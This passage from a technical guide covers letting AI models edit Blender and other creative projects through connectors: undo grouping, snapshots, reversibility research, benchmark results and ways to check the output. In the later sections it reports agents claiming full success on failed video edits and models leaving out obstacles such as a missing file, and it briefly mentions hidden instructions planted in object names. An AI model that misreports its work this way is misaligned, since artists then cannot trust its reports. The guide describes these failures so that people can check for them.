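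If the apartment belonged to an unreleased series, the studio should name the model, provider and plan in its request to the client, and list the kinds of data that would leave the studio. It should list pictures separately, because a client might allow object names but refuse screenshots. If the client refuses screenshots, the artist has to block `look` and identify unclear objects by hand. The studio should also state whether the edited scene will be part of the final delivery, since Netflix requires written approval for AI output in final deliverables.

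*Content security inseparable from overall cybersecurity* (Roseveare, 2026) describes the Trusted Partner Network's analysis of its own assessments, which found that most organisations had basic policies but applied technical controls inconsistently from day to day. An artist using a connector can guard against this by repeating the three tests from Blender's Python console at the start of every job, because a temporary firewall exception from the previous job may still be in place.

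## Making the model's changes reversible

Isolation protects the original scene, but the artist still needs a way to reverse a bad batch of changes in the working copy without losing hours of good work. Undo is the quickest way, but it works only in the open session and only for changes the program has recorded. To reverse anything else, the artist needs a copy saved before the job started. Neither method can retrieve an image that the connector has already sent to another company.

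### How undo works

A creative program keeps a list of recent changes in memory, and each entry is an undo step. In Blender, most steps come from operators, the commands behind its buttons and menu items. If an operator changes the project, its developer should give the operator the `UNDO` option so that Blender adds a step each time it finishes. Blender's *Operator(bpy_struct)* warns that without this option, the user may be unable to undo the change or may undo it along with earlier edits, and in many cases the data can become corrupt or the program can crash.

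Blender keeps 32 undo steps by default and allows up to 256. Maya, another 3D program, keeps 50 and also offers an unlimited history, which can take a lot of memory. Undo in Blender can use a lot of memory too. UPBGE's *PreferencesEdit(bpy_struct)*, the reference for a program derived from Blender, describes global undo as keeping a full copy of the file in memory.

The steps also have a fixed order. According to the developers' notes in Blender's *Undo System*, Blender has to pass through every step between the current state and the one the user wants, so the user can't undo the third-last change and keep the last two. Blender's *Undo & Redo* adds that if the user undoes some steps and then makes a new change, Blender discards the undone steps. Quitting clears the history, even if the user saved the file first.

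### Grouping a script's changes into one step

A model's script often changes Blender's data directly, without going through an operator that records an undo step. Version 1.2 of the community add-on, *Blender MCP* (Ahuja, 2025), runs the model's script from a timer and adds no undo step itself. If the script renames forty objects, the new names could end up in the same undo step as whatever the artist does next. Later versions may behave differently, and the official add-on needs checking too. An artist can test either add-on in a minute by moving a scrap cube by hand, asking the model to rename it, and pressing Ctrl-Z once to see whether only the name changes back.

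If the test fails, the script can add the step with Blender's `undo_push` function. Blender's developers call this an advanced feature, so it's worth repeating the test afterwards. In this example, `names` is the approved list of old and new names from the renaming script shown earlier:

```python
import bpy

try:
    for old, new in names.items():
        bpy.data.objects[old].name = new
finally:
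    bpy.ops.ed.undo_push(message="Rename, list 3 of 10")
```

Python runs the `finally` block even if the loop stops with an error. In the fault described at the start, a script added modifiers to 70 pieces of furniture and then stopped at a lamp. With the `finally` block, those 70 modifiers would form their own undo step, and the artist could undo them before the model tried again. Blender's developers similarly advise that an operator that fails after changing some data should either reverse those changes itself or report that it finished, because Blender adds no undo step for a cancelled operator.

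Other programs have their own ways of grouping changes:

| Program | How a script makes one undo step | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Blender | `undo_push` after direct changes, or an operator with the `UNDO` option | Direct changes with no step of their own can join another one |
| Photoshop | A plug-in calls `suspendHistory` before the changes and `resumeHistory` after them | Each document has its own history |
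| After Effects | `app.beginUndoGroup()` before the changes and `app.endUndoGroup()` after them | An error can leave the group open |
| Cinema 4D | `StartUndo()`, then `AddUndo()` for each change, then `EndUndo()` | The step leaves out any change without an `AddUndo()` |
| Unity | `Undo.RecordObject()` before each change, then `Undo.CollapseUndoOperations()` | Undo misses any change the script didn't record |

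Blender also has an option that merges repeated runs of the same operator into a single undo step, according to its *Operator Type Flag Items*. Photoshop keeps a separate history for each file, so if an agent makes the same edit in many files, as in Adobe's campaign example, the artist would have to undo it in each one. Closing a file discards its history.

In mcp-cinema4d, the `batch` tool groups its operations into one undo step. Moltenbrey reports Maxon as saying that, with its own server, the undo history breaks down each batch of changes made through MCP. That could mean one entry per batch or one per change. An artist can find out by asking for three cubes in one request and pressing undo once.

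Connector developers should take undo code from the application developer's own examples rather than from a model's advice. In *Advice on implementing undo/redo in a Tool*, SteveHill3D describes asking three AI assistants how to handle undo in a Cinema 4D tool and getting three different answers. A specialist at Maxon, Cinema 4D's developer, then pointed to an official code example.

Some changes create no undo step, however carefully the model writes its script. A forum answer in *Can i do something in an extension without undo?* explains that SketchUp's `move!` method moves a group or component without recording the change for undo. An add-on may also keep data that the application's undo doesn't track. *Undo system* describes this problem in Bonsai, a Blender add-on for building models, which stores part of its information in a separate dataset. The developers of such an add-on have to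 synchronize the two sets of data themselves, or an undo would restore a wall on screen but leave the building data unchanged.

### Large steps and small steps

Suppose a model makes 50 changes and each becomes its own undo step. With Blender's default settings, the artist can undo only the last 32 steps, so the first 18 changes stay in place and the artist can't undo their own earlier work either. If the script groups all 50 changes into one step, pressing Ctrl-Z once reverses them all, but the artist can't undo one bad change and keep the other 49.

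If each of the apartment's 400 renames were a separate undo step, 368 of them could not be undone. Making the whole job a single step would mean that undoing one bad name undoes all 400. The artist approves the names one list at a time, in ten lists of 40, so a good compromise is to make each list one step. The ten steps fit easily within the undo limit, and each one matches a decision the artist made.

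Small steps can also slow a program down. MarioCada (2026), in *Access to the "undo"-system via the applications preferences AND scripting*, describes a script for Substance Painter, Adobe's program for painting textures on 3D models. The script processed 544 layers one by one and created so many undo steps that the program became very slow after three or more runs. MarioCada found no setting to limit the undo history and no way to control it from a script. In a program like that, a saved copy is the only practical way to reverse a large job.

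Even with sensible groups, the fixed order of the history causes trouble. If the artist notices a problem in list 4 after the model has applied list 10, undo would also remove lists 5 to 10. Reversing the approved list avoids this, because it contains every old name:

```python
names = {new: old for old, new in names.items()}
```

The artist adds this line below list 4 and runs the same renaming code again. The code's checks still apply, so if someone has renamed the lampshade by hand in the meantime, the script finds that an expected name is missing and stops before changing anything. The approved lists are worth keeping outside the scene. Storing the old names inside it would be convenient but would also preserve any instruction hidden in a purchased object's name, where another model could read it later.

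### When the artist edits between the model's steps

Blender keeps one undo history for the session and doesn't separate the artist's steps from the model's. If the model renames a batch, the artist moves a sofa, and the model renames another batch, undoing the first batch also undoes the sofa's move.

The result is worse when the model's changes don't have their own undo step. In *"undo" undoes LLM accepted changes*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports accepting a model's changes and making a small edit by hand, after which one undo reverted both. Similarly, an artist who moves a lamp slightly after the model has renamed 40 objects could lose the new names by undoing the move.

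Some connectors let the model undo changes itself, which adds the risk that it will undo the artist's work instead of its own. According to Glama, the independent blender-lab-mcp-client has undo and redo tools that take no inputs and act on the last operation in Blender. Glama's *Undo* describes a similar tool for the image editor Photopea that lets the model choose how many steps to go back. Neither tool lets the model specify which change to reverse. If the artist has moved a lamp since the model's mistake, the model's undo call moves the lamp back and leaves the mistake in place.

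The number of undo steps can also be hard to predict. Documentation on Mintlify for a game-engine connector warns that some calls create no undo step and others create several. It suggests saving the state before an operation instead of relying on undo. For the apartment, the simplest rule is for the artist to leave the scene alone while a batch is running, then check the result and save a numbered version before editing by hand.

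### What undo does not cover

Undo in mcp-cinema4d can't reverse actions such as saving and rendering. The tool that closes a document discards unsaved changes only if explicitly told to, but the tool that stops an extra copy of Cinema 4D discards them automatically. According to Claude Code Marketplaces, the developers advise backing up or committing the scene before first using the connector, and starting on a throwaway project.

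Undo has similar limits in most creative programs:

| Action | Why undo doesn't help | What to do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Saving over the project | Undo changes the open scene and leaves the file on disk alone | Save under a new name |
| Opening another document | The program may clear the history of the first one | Save the first document |
| Rendering or exporting over an earlier file | The history doesn't contain output files | Use a new folder for each run |
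| Changing a linked texture or library | It is a separate file, and other projects may use it | Make the library read-only |
| Uploading a file or sending a message | Other people may have seen or copied it | Wait until the artist has approved the result |
| Spending credits on generated assets | The provider has already done the work | Block the tool or set a spending limit |

Saving over the file is less serious while the session is open, because the artist can undo the changes and save again. Blender also keeps the previous version by default, in a file ending in `.blend1`. But it keeps only one, so if a script saves after every batch, the second save replaces the last good version with a bad one.

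Adobe's planned local integrations would let an agent combine reversible edits with actions that can't be undone. If it posts its result in Slack, as in Adobe's example, undoing the edits in Photoshop would restore the layers, but colleagues would still have the picture. Uploads and messages should therefore come at the end of a job and require separate approval.

### Editable files and recoverable originals

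Adobe's promise that layers and sequences will remain editable doesn't mean that the artist can get the original back.

In Adobe's demonstration, ChatGPT translated a poster into Portuguese. A designer can edit the new text layer, but if the agent replaced the old wording and saved, the file no longer contains the old wording. Similarly, an agent that paints over part of a photograph can leave an editable layer without the original pixels. In Premiere, deleting clips from a sequence leaves the source footage intact, and the editor can still work on the sequence, but it no longer shows where each deleted clip began and ended.

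Non-destructive editing comes closer to what the artist needs because the program stores the change separately from the original. In Photoshop, an adjustment layer changes the colours of the layers below without altering their pixels, and a mask hides part of a layer without erasing it. Blender's modifiers work similarly. The artist can ask for these methods, for example by telling the model to "hide the partner's logo" instead of "delete the partner's logo".

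In the apartment job, the Decimate modifiers are non-destructive, so the artist can delete them next month and get the furniture's full detail back. If a script applies the modifiers, however, the reduced shape becomes permanent. Renaming always overwrites the old name, so the artist needs the saved lists to restore it. Even a non-destructive edit can be reversed only while the underlying layer or mesh survives, and a later script could delete it.

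When the integrations ship, a buyer can test Adobe's claim by having an agent change a copy of a typical file, then saving, closing and reopening it, which clears the history. If the designer can still recover the original by switching layers or effects on and off, the edit was non-destructive. If not, the file is editable but the original exists only in the backup.

### Research on reversible actions for AI agents

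Researchers studied reversible actions before language models could use tools. In classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the starting state. Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) trained reinforcement-learning agents to avoid states they couldn't reliably leave.

Few current agent systems can reverse what they do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and state in language-model agents, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes different abilities, such as correcting a fact in an agent's memory and the even rarer ability to reverse an outside effect like a payment.

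*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the information in an agent's context from the agent's effects on the world. Software can always shorten the context, but it can restore the world only if the agent's actions can be undone. When an artist edits an earlier message in a chat, the model's later replies disappear, but its changes to the Blender scene remain. If the artist instead presses Ctrl-Z in Blender to undo a renaming, the conversation still contains the new names. The artist should then ask the model to read the scene again before it continues.

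The same paper defines an action *a* as reversible if a second action *a*⁻¹ cancels it:

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

Here ∘ means "after" and id means "no change". The definition covers only a reversal that immediately follows the action. If the artist makes an edit *b* after the model's change *a*, reversing *a* should keep *b*, but going back to the starting state would remove both.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested three ways to undo an agent's changes to four text files. In some tests, someone else edited the file after the agent did. Restoring a complete saved copy erased the later edit in all eight of those tests. Restoring the old version only if nobody had edited the file since kept the later edit every time, but left the agent's change in place. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's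 change when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both were on the same line, a person had to decide.

They found the same problem in a database. An agent created a table, and someone then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its starting state but also erased that row. A test that compared only the starting and final states would have counted this as a success.

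These results carry over to creative work, except that standard text-merging tools can't combine two versions of a Blender or Photoshop file, so restoring a snapshot replaces the whole file. The reversed list of names is a partial substitute for merging because it changes only the names from one batch, and its checks stop it if those names have changed since.

Waghmare and Sufi also sort tools into five classes by how far someone can reverse their effects. They didn't study creative software, so the examples in the last column apply their definitions to the apartment:

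| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Listing the objects |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the user can write it back and no outsider has seen the change | Renaming objects in a private copy, with the old names saved |
| R2, compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable state at a known cost | Deleting an imported chair, which may leave unused materials in the file |
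| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person or an open-ended effort | Overwriting a file that only the studio's administrator can restore |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Sending a confidential picture to another company |

They applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 fell in R4. That share is rough, because the labels are drafts and depend on judgement. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI model, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were stricter than the draft.

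MCP's tool annotations are a poor substitute for such a classification. When the researchers converted annotations into classes, the result differed from the draft label for 118 of 481 tools. An annotation can mark a tool as destructive but cannot indicate that a second action would repair the damage.

A tool's name alone doesn't determine its class either. In another experiment, the researchers closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tabs restored text in simple fields in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and all three browsers lost text from a rich-text editor. These tests were small and used made-up content, but they are still a good reason to test undo in the exact program and version the studio uses.

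*CoAgent* (2026) describes a way to build reversal into each tool. The first part of the tool saves whatever a later reversal will need, the second makes the change and the third restores the earlier state. The saving has to come first, because a change often destroys the information needed to reverse it. Applied to the invented `set_face_reduction` tool, the extra parts could look like this:

```python
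def prepare(object_name):
    mod = bpy.data.objects[object_name].modifiers.get("Reduce")
    return None if mod is None else mod.ratio

def reverse(object_name, old_ratio):
    obj = bpy.data.objects[object_name]
    if old_ratio is None:
        obj.modifiers.remove(obj.modifiers["Reduce"])
    else:
        obj.modifiers["Reduce"].ratio = old_ratio
```

`reverse` restores the modifier's old ratio, or removes the modifier if the chair had none before the call. Another argument for typed tools is that the developer can write this function, because the tool makes only one kind of change. A code-execution tool has no equivalent, since nobody knows in advance what the model's script will change, so a snapshot has to cover everything.

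CoAgent treats payments and outgoing mail as actions that can't be undone. It delays each one until the agents ahead in the order have committed their work and no longer need to undo anything. A studio can apply the same rule by hand, sending files only after the artist has accepted them.

Before a tool call runs, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse it, and rejects the call if the chances of reversal are too low. The version evaluated in the paper checks the planned sequence against the current state but doesn't simulate the complete state afterwards. The paper contrasts POLAR with two other systems. SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) has a language model write compensating actions when it plans the job, and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS (Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps a stack of the actions it has taken, and an undo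 agent reverses them if the job goes wrong.

In creative software, it is useful to work out how to undo changes before making them, even without such a system. The artist can ask the model how it would reverse each batch of changes, then test that method on a few objects. A written plan isn't enough, because the model may be wrong about what its script changes.

Restoring a project doesn't undo what the model bought or sent, so a model that retries the job from a snapshot could spend credits on the same 3D asset twice. ACRFence (Zheng et al., 2026) keeps a record of irreversible effects so that agents don't repeat them when they return to an earlier checkpoint and retry. The artist should check what the first attempt bought or sent before restarting.

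### Protecting the apartment scene

1. **Save the scene and take a snapshot.** The snapshot needs the Blender file, its textures and any other Blender files it links to. Keep it where the account or virtual machine running Blender can't write, because a script that can damage the project could also delete a backup beside it. A synchronised cloud folder is no substitute on its own, since it may copy the damage too. Photoshop's History panel also has "snapshots", but they disappear when the document closes.

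2. **Restore the snapshot as a test.** Copy it to an empty folder and open it with automatic scripts off. The scene should contain 400 objects and no missing textures, and a test frame should match one from the original. Disconnect or rename the original texture folder during the test, or Blender may load the old files and hide a gap in the backup.

3. **Work on a copy with a new name.** The model gets `apartment_work.blend`, and the original stays closed. The copy can still link to shared textures, so these remain read-only.

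4. **Save a numbered version after each approved list.** Undo covers mistakes within a batch, and the numbered files cover anything the artist notices later. If each file takes up 1.5 GB (an invented figure), the ten versions need 15 GB.

5. **Keep the furniture changes as modifiers.** The script `reduce.py` adds Decimate modifiers without applying them and saves the result as a new file. If the reduction looks too strong, the artist can change the ratio and run the script again on the renamed scene.

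6. **Give every render and export its own folder.** This also keeps the pictures from before and after the job, which the artist needs for comparison.

7. **Keep the snapshot until the client has accepted the work.** If other people have edited the scene since, don't restore the snapshot over their version. Open it separately and copy across only the objects or settings that need repair.

A studio that repeats such jobs should replace the numbered files with version control, which stores each approved state with a note of who changed it and why. Git alone works best with text, and its repositories can grow very large when they store many versions of a scene. Git LFS keeps the large files in separate storage, and many game studios use Perforce for the same purpose. Both let one person lock a file while working on it. Locking matters more for scenes than for code because a team can't easily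 merge two people's changes to the same Blender file. The artist should hold the lock while the model is working, and commit a version before the job and after each approved batch.

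## Running a job and checking the result

A snapshot helps only if someone notices that the project needs to be restored. In recent tests, language models operated creative software with few errors but often produced the wrong result, and in one large test their final messages nearly always reported success anyway. The artist therefore needs to check the result without relying on the model's report.

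### How well current models do the work

People who ask for an edit usually describe a look and leave the steps to the editor. *GoldiBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work this way in five programs: darktable and RawTherapee for photographs, GIMP for images, Inkscape for vector drawings and Blender for 3D. Each of the 500 tasks has a starting image and a target image, which the researchers made by applying settings hidden from the model.

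Each task came in three levels of difficulty. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of two models passed, either by writing the settings as a program or by using the application with mouse and keyboard.

| What the model received | Claude Opus 5.5, program | GPT-6.1 Sol, program | Claude Opus 5.5, mouse and keyboard | GPT-6.1 Sol, mouse and keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tools and their exact values | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 89.5 |
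| The target image and the tools | 13.4 | 19.0 | 13.7 | 32.7 |
| The target image only | 6.8 | 13.4 | 8.6 | 17.8 |

The models could use the tools but misjudged how strongly to apply them. Giving them the application's full manual made almost no difference. Both models could render up to four times and compare each result with the target, but at the middle level they stopped after the first render in at least 99.8 per cent of tasks. When the researchers made them use all four renders, Opus 5.5's pass rate rose from 13 to 30 per cent and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 19 to 50 per cent.

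The request to lower the detail of the apartment's background furniture has the same weakness, because it doesn't include an amount. The artist can instead ask the model to halve the number of faces, and to render, compare and adjust several times before it reports back.

For 3D modelling, Liu and colleagues had seven models rebuild 100 objects in Blender by writing Python. The scores below are the average similarity between the finished shape and the original, measured with Uni3D, a model that compares 3D shapes. A perfect match scores 1.

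| Model | One fixed picture | Four fixed pictures | Views the model chose | Full access, including measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.725 | 0.748 | 0.871 | 0.927 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 0.832 | 0.884 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.715 | 0.745 | 0.823 | 0.879 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.740 | 0.768 | 0.809 | 0.857 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.678 | 0.713 | 0.819 | 0.848 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.728 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.783 |
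| MiniMax M3 | 0.495 | 0.577 | 0.482 | 0.679 |

Five of the models did better when they chose their own views than when they were given four fixed pictures, and the other two did worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked at the target only about five times per object and tended to stop early. MiniMax M3 looked about 32 times, often at much the same view. Even with full access, the models made errors on thin, repeated and many-part shapes, which are common in furniture. In a test on ten objects, adding the dimensions of the object and its parts to the four pictures cut Opus 5's geometric error by about 44 per cent.

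A 3D model of a room can look right even when objects in it are half a metre out of place. In *Agent2BIM*, Wang and García de Soto (2026) connected GPT-6 Astra to Blender through MCP and asked it to model a real laboratory with 103 components, such as tables, monitors and wall sockets. From five panoramic photographs and the width of one door, GPT-6 Astra recognised 100 components but placed only 9 within 20 cm of their true position. With a two- to three-minute scan from a phone that measures distance, it found all 103 and placed 88 within 20 cm. A professional laser scan without photographs gave precise positions, but GPT-6 Astra missed 16 components, including 7 of the 16 monitors, whose dark screens reflect little laser light. The study covers two scenes with one run per type of input, so these figures could easily change in a repeat.

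Video edits also have to be judged on quality, which is harder. *Timeline-Bench* (Gupta, Arora and Tankala, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 56 real assignments, each with raw footage and a brief. The best combination, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex with some general editing advice, passed every test on 15 assignments (27 per cent). The average pass rate across all combinations was 14 per cent. Of the 771 failed runs, 562 met all the technical and written requirements and failed only on quality. Professional editors who compared the results with a human edit preferred the human one in 83.5 per cent of judgements, mostly for its polish, choice of shots, graphics and transitions.

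One agent in that test used the mouse and keyboard to work in the editing program DaVinci Resolve, and it passed 2 of the 56 tasks. Nearly a fifth of its rejected videos still contained slates, crew talk or repeated takes, including one in which an editor could hear somebody call "Action!"

None of these tests covers the latest models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Scores for the same tasks may have risen since, but the differences between tasks still help show where to check. Exact instructions are fairly safe, while positions, amounts and matters of taste need a closer look.

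### Mistakes that need no attacker

A model can damage a project even if the project contains no hostile instructions. The simplest way is by changing the wrong object. In the apartment, a model that misidentifies the armchair nearest the camera as background furniture will give it a `BG-` name and later halve its detail.

A correct change can also have unwanted effects elsewhere. Several Blender objects can share one material, so a model that darkens the wood of a background table may darken a picture frame in the foreground too. The script would have changed the table as intended, and the model's reply would not mention the frame.

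Some damage doesn't show in a still frame. If another file uses a chair from the apartment, it finds the chair by name, so renaming the chair breaks the link. Changing the scene's unit settings can alter measurements or the size of an exported model. A script that detaches an object's animation may leave the animation data in the open file, but Blender can discard that data after a save because nothing uses it any more.

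Models also miss things when they only analyse a scene. In Blender's test, described earlier, the model overlooked the Solidify modifier that doubles the coat's polygons in the final render. The developers note that Simplify, a setting that limits detail across a scene, would also have changed the result if it had been on. An artist who asks for a polygon count should say whether it is for the working view or the final render.

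Existing information can also mislead a language model. Wang and García de Soto repeated some runs with a rough older model of the laboratory, in which somebody had placed the lights without measuring. GPT-6 Astra's average error in placing the lights was 11 cm when it worked from a video alone and 59 cm when it also had the older model. The names already in the apartment scene pose a similar risk. If somebody named a lampshade `vase_02`, the language model may rename it `vase_blue_02` without looking at the object.

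Doing more than the artist asked is harder to define. In Blender's typing test, the model renamed `GRP-rocks`, which some artists would welcome. The developers' page gives the new name as `GRP-pebble` in one place and `GRP-pebbles` in another, so the only way to know what a model called something is to look in the file.

An agent's final message is weak evidence that the job succeeded. In the video-editing test by Gupta and colleagues, the agents claimed full success in 93 per cent of all runs, and in 95.5 per cent of the runs whose video failed a test. Most had checked their own output, but mainly for technical defects. Only 5.5 per cent of the problems they reported concerned pacing, story or choice of shots, compared with 66 per cent of the human editors' notes.

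Newer models aren't necessarily better at reporting problems. OpenAI found in November 2026 that, in two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. When working on the apartment, a model might find that the texture for a rug is missing, skip the rug and report that the job is complete.

The prototype by Gao and Juluri includes an instruction for the model to do nothing if the object it should change isn't there. This prevents accidental duplicates, but the model will also skip a change without warning if the object's name is misspelt. A safer rule would have the script skip the object and list it in the reply.

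GPT-6 Astra's reports disclosed more in the laboratory study. Each run ended with an inventory and a list of open issues, and the model labelled its reconstructions from photographs and video as unverified estimates. The same two lists are worth requesting at the end of every job because they show where to look first. However, the model's checks in that study tested only whether the result fitted the model's own assumptions.

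### From a plan to the full job

1. **Ask for a plan before any change.** One of Blender's test prompts has the model suggest descriptive names and apply them only "if approved". For a larger job, the plan should also state which objects the model will leave alone and how it will recognise a failure. In a small test with the older GPT-4.1, Gao and Juluri found that splitting a modelling job into short steps reduced errors.

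2. **Run the job on five objects.** Choose difficult ones, because a plain box will probably go well. The five below are invented examples.

| Trial object | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| A dining chair that shares its mesh with five others | A change to the mesh affects all six |
| The light inside the floor lamp | The script expects a surface |
| A ceiling fan with animation | The blades stop turning or lose their parent |
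| A cushion with several modifiers | The new modifier has the wrong place in the order |
| A cabinet that another file links to | The new name breaks the link |

3. **Inspect all five.** Look at each object from more than one side, read its list of modifiers and play any animation. Then save the copy under a new name, close it and open it again, because some losses appear only after reopening.

4. **Run the rest with the same code.** If the model rewrites the script after the trial, the trial no longer tells the artist much, and the new version needs its own five objects. For the names, this stage consists of the approved lists of up to 40.

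5. **Compare the whole project before and after.** The trial covers only 5 of 400 objects, so rare faults will usually get past it.

If a correction doesn't work, another round may not help either. In Gao and Juluri's prototype, quality often stopped improving or got worse after three rounds. After three failed corrections, the artist should return to the last good version and change the plan or do that part by hand.

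### Comparing the project's structure

A structural comparison lists the facts about every object in both versions of a project and shows the differences. It can find a lost parent or an extra modifier that nobody would see in a picture. The renaming complicates this, because `Cube.017` in the old file has to match `lampshade_floor_lamp` in the new one. The approved lists provide the match:

```python
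import bpy

def describe(names={}):
    def label(obj):
        return names.get(obj.name, obj.name) if obj else None

    table = {}
    for obj in bpy.context.scene.objects:
        anim = obj.animation_data
        table[label(obj)] = {
            "type": obj.type,
            "parent": label(obj.parent),
            "place": [round(x, 4) for row in obj.matrix_world for x in row],
            "materials": [slot.name for slot in obj.material_slots],
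            "modifiers": [[m.name, m.show_viewport, m.show_render]
                          for m in obj.modifiers],
            "animation": anim.action.name if anim and anim.action else None,
        }
    return table
```

The artist or a technical colleague joins all ten lists into `names` and runs `describe(names)` on the original, then reopens the renamed copy and runs `describe()` on it. If the job changed only the names, the two tables are identical. After the furniture step, the only difference should be one extra modifier called `Reduce` on each of the 120 background pieces. With the fault described at the start, 70 pieces would show both `Reduce` and `Reduce.001`.

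The function records whether each modifier is active in the working view and in the final render, the distinction the model missed on the coat. A studio that worries about changes to the meshes themselves can add vertex counts to the record, and one that exports to a game engine can add the unit settings.

Someone should write and test this script before the job and keep it unchanged. If the model writes a new check afterwards, the check can repeat the mistake that caused the fault. For example, if the model has mistaken the foreground armchair for background furniture, its check will count the loss of half the armchair's faces as correct.

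### Comparing renders

The before and after pictures need the same camera, frame, resolution and render settings, including the one that controls random noise. After the renaming, the pictures should be practically identical. After the furniture step, small differences along the edges of background pieces are normal, but a difference in the foreground is a fault.

A program can subtract one picture from the other and report the size of the difference. Yang and colleagues used CIEDE2000, a formula for how different two colours look to people, usually written as ΔE. They measured how much of the intended change a model had achieved:

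closeness = 1 − ΔE(result, target) / ΔE(start, target)

An exact match scores 1, and an unchanged picture scores 0. If the starting image is 10 units from the target and the result is 3 units away, the score is 0.7, just below the pass mark of 0.75. A negative score means the edit moved the picture away from the target. This measure needs a target, which an artist can make by finishing one shot by hand before asking the model to match the others.

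The average difference over a whole picture can hide a small fault. Suppose a door handle covering 200 pixels disappears from a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, changing the colours there by 50 units. The average difference for the frame is only 0.005. If the program divides the frame into squares of 64 by 64 pixels, the square with the handle has an average of about 2.4 and is easy to find. The artist should therefore check the worst squares as well as the overall average.

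Measuring an edit is more reliable than showing both pictures to a model and asking whether the edit worked. PSBench, a set of 600 Photoshop tasks, includes checks for non-destructive editing, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). PSBench also uses a model as a judge, without showing it the correct result. When Yang and colleagues tried that judging method with five openly available models, the models passed 84 per cent of correct edits, but also 55 per cent of edits at half the correct strength and 58 per cent at triple strength.

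Better judges still make mistakes. When Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol could see the target, they correctly judged 86 per cent of edits with a known answer, compared with 80 per cent for people. An artist comparing two renders by eye should therefore also have the measured difference.

A matching picture also doesn't prove that the project is sound. Under the same judging method, an image generator that never opened Photoshop passed 86 to 96 per cent of the hard PSBench tasks by drawing a new picture, which would give a designer no layers to edit. In the apartment, the camera shows one side of the room, so finding faults behind the camera or later in the animation requires extra views and frames.

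### Rules that must hold throughout

Some facts about a project should stay the same whatever task the model is doing. A script can check them after every batch and stop the job if one has changed.

| Rule for the apartment | Fault that it finds |
|---|---|
| The scene contains 400 objects | A deleted or duplicated object |
| No texture or linked file is missing | A broken path |
| Units, frame rate and frame range are as before | Altered scale or timing |
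| Cameras and lights have the same positions and settings | A change outside the job |
| Every animated object has the same animation as before | Lost movement |
| Each background piece has at most one `Reduce` modifier, and nothing else has any | A repeated run or a wrong target |

An object count alone is a weak rule, because a script that deletes one chair and duplicates another still leaves the count at 400. It works better alongside the structural comparison, which would show which chair was deleted.

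Blender's developers suggest their own checklist as a prompt they haven't yet explored: meshes without gaps or faulty edges, a material on every object, names that follow the convention and no absolute file paths. Many real scenes would fail it before a language model changed anything, so the artist should run the checks on the original first and then look only for new failures.

Some rules should cover files outside the project. If the apartment's textures are in a shared library, for instance, the job should leave that library unchanged, and a script can check this by comparing the library's file sizes and dates before and after the job.

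### Sampling 60 objects or checking all 400

A person has to compare names with objects, because a script can't check whether the object named `lampshade_floor_lamp` is a lampshade. If each comparison takes ten seconds (an invented figure), checking all 400 objects would take about 67 minutes, and checking a random sample of 60 would take ten minutes.

Suppose that 18 names are wrong. The chance that the first object in the sample has a correct name is 382 out of 400. If it does, the chance for the second is 381 out of 399, and so on for 60 objects:

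(382 × 381 × … × 323) / (400 × 399 × … × 341) ≈ 0.05

So there is about a one in twenty chance that the artist checks 60 objects, finds no error and misses all 18. The chance is much higher when there are fewer faults:

| Faulty objects among the 400 | Chance that a random sample of 60 contains none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85 per cent |
| 5 | 44 per cent |
| 9 | 23 per cent |
| 18 | 5 per cent |

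If only five objects are faulty, the artist would have to check 180 to reduce the chance of missing all five to one in twenty. Checking a sample therefore usually catches a common mistake, such as a wrong naming style, but can easily miss a single broken link.

An automatic check of all 400 objects takes a few seconds and has no sampling error. If the rule is right, the check finds the single object that lost its parent, but it finds only faults that somebody wrote a rule for. In the apartment, the script should check parents, positions, materials, modifiers and animation on every object, and the artist should spend the ten minutes checking whether the names make sense.

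These figures apply only if the sample is random. A program should choose the objects, because the model may favour ones it found easy, and the artist may look mostly at the middle of the room. The artist should check all 120 background pieces, since a wrong `BG-` name leads to lost detail. If the sample contains an error, the artist should correct it, work out why it happened, and look for every other object misnamed for the same reason.

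Wang and García de Soto propose using a second agent as an independent checker. It would receive the evidence and the finished model, then send corrections to the first agent. They haven't tested this. An artist could try it by opening a new conversation, supplying pictures of the objects without their names, and asking the model to name them. If the two sets of names differ, a person decides between them. Agreement is less informative, because two copies of the same model may misread a shape in the same way.

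### Stopping a job

The stop button in the client normally ends the model's turn, so the model makes no further tool calls. It doesn't undo the changes already made, and it may not interrupt a script the add-on has already started. Blender usually can't respond to anything else while a script is running, so its window may freeze until the script ends.

The artist can test this in a scrap scene by asking the model to run the following code, which adds an empty marker every five seconds for a minute:

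```python
import bpy, time

for i in range(12):
    marker = bpy.data.objects.new(f"stop_test_{i:02}", None)
    bpy.context.scene.collection.objects.link(marker)
    time.sleep(5)
```

The artist presses stop after about 15 seconds and waits for the full minute. If the scene then contains 12 markers, the button stopped the model but not the script, and short batches are the best protection. If each call handles a list of 40 names, a stop that takes effect only between calls lets at most one list finish.

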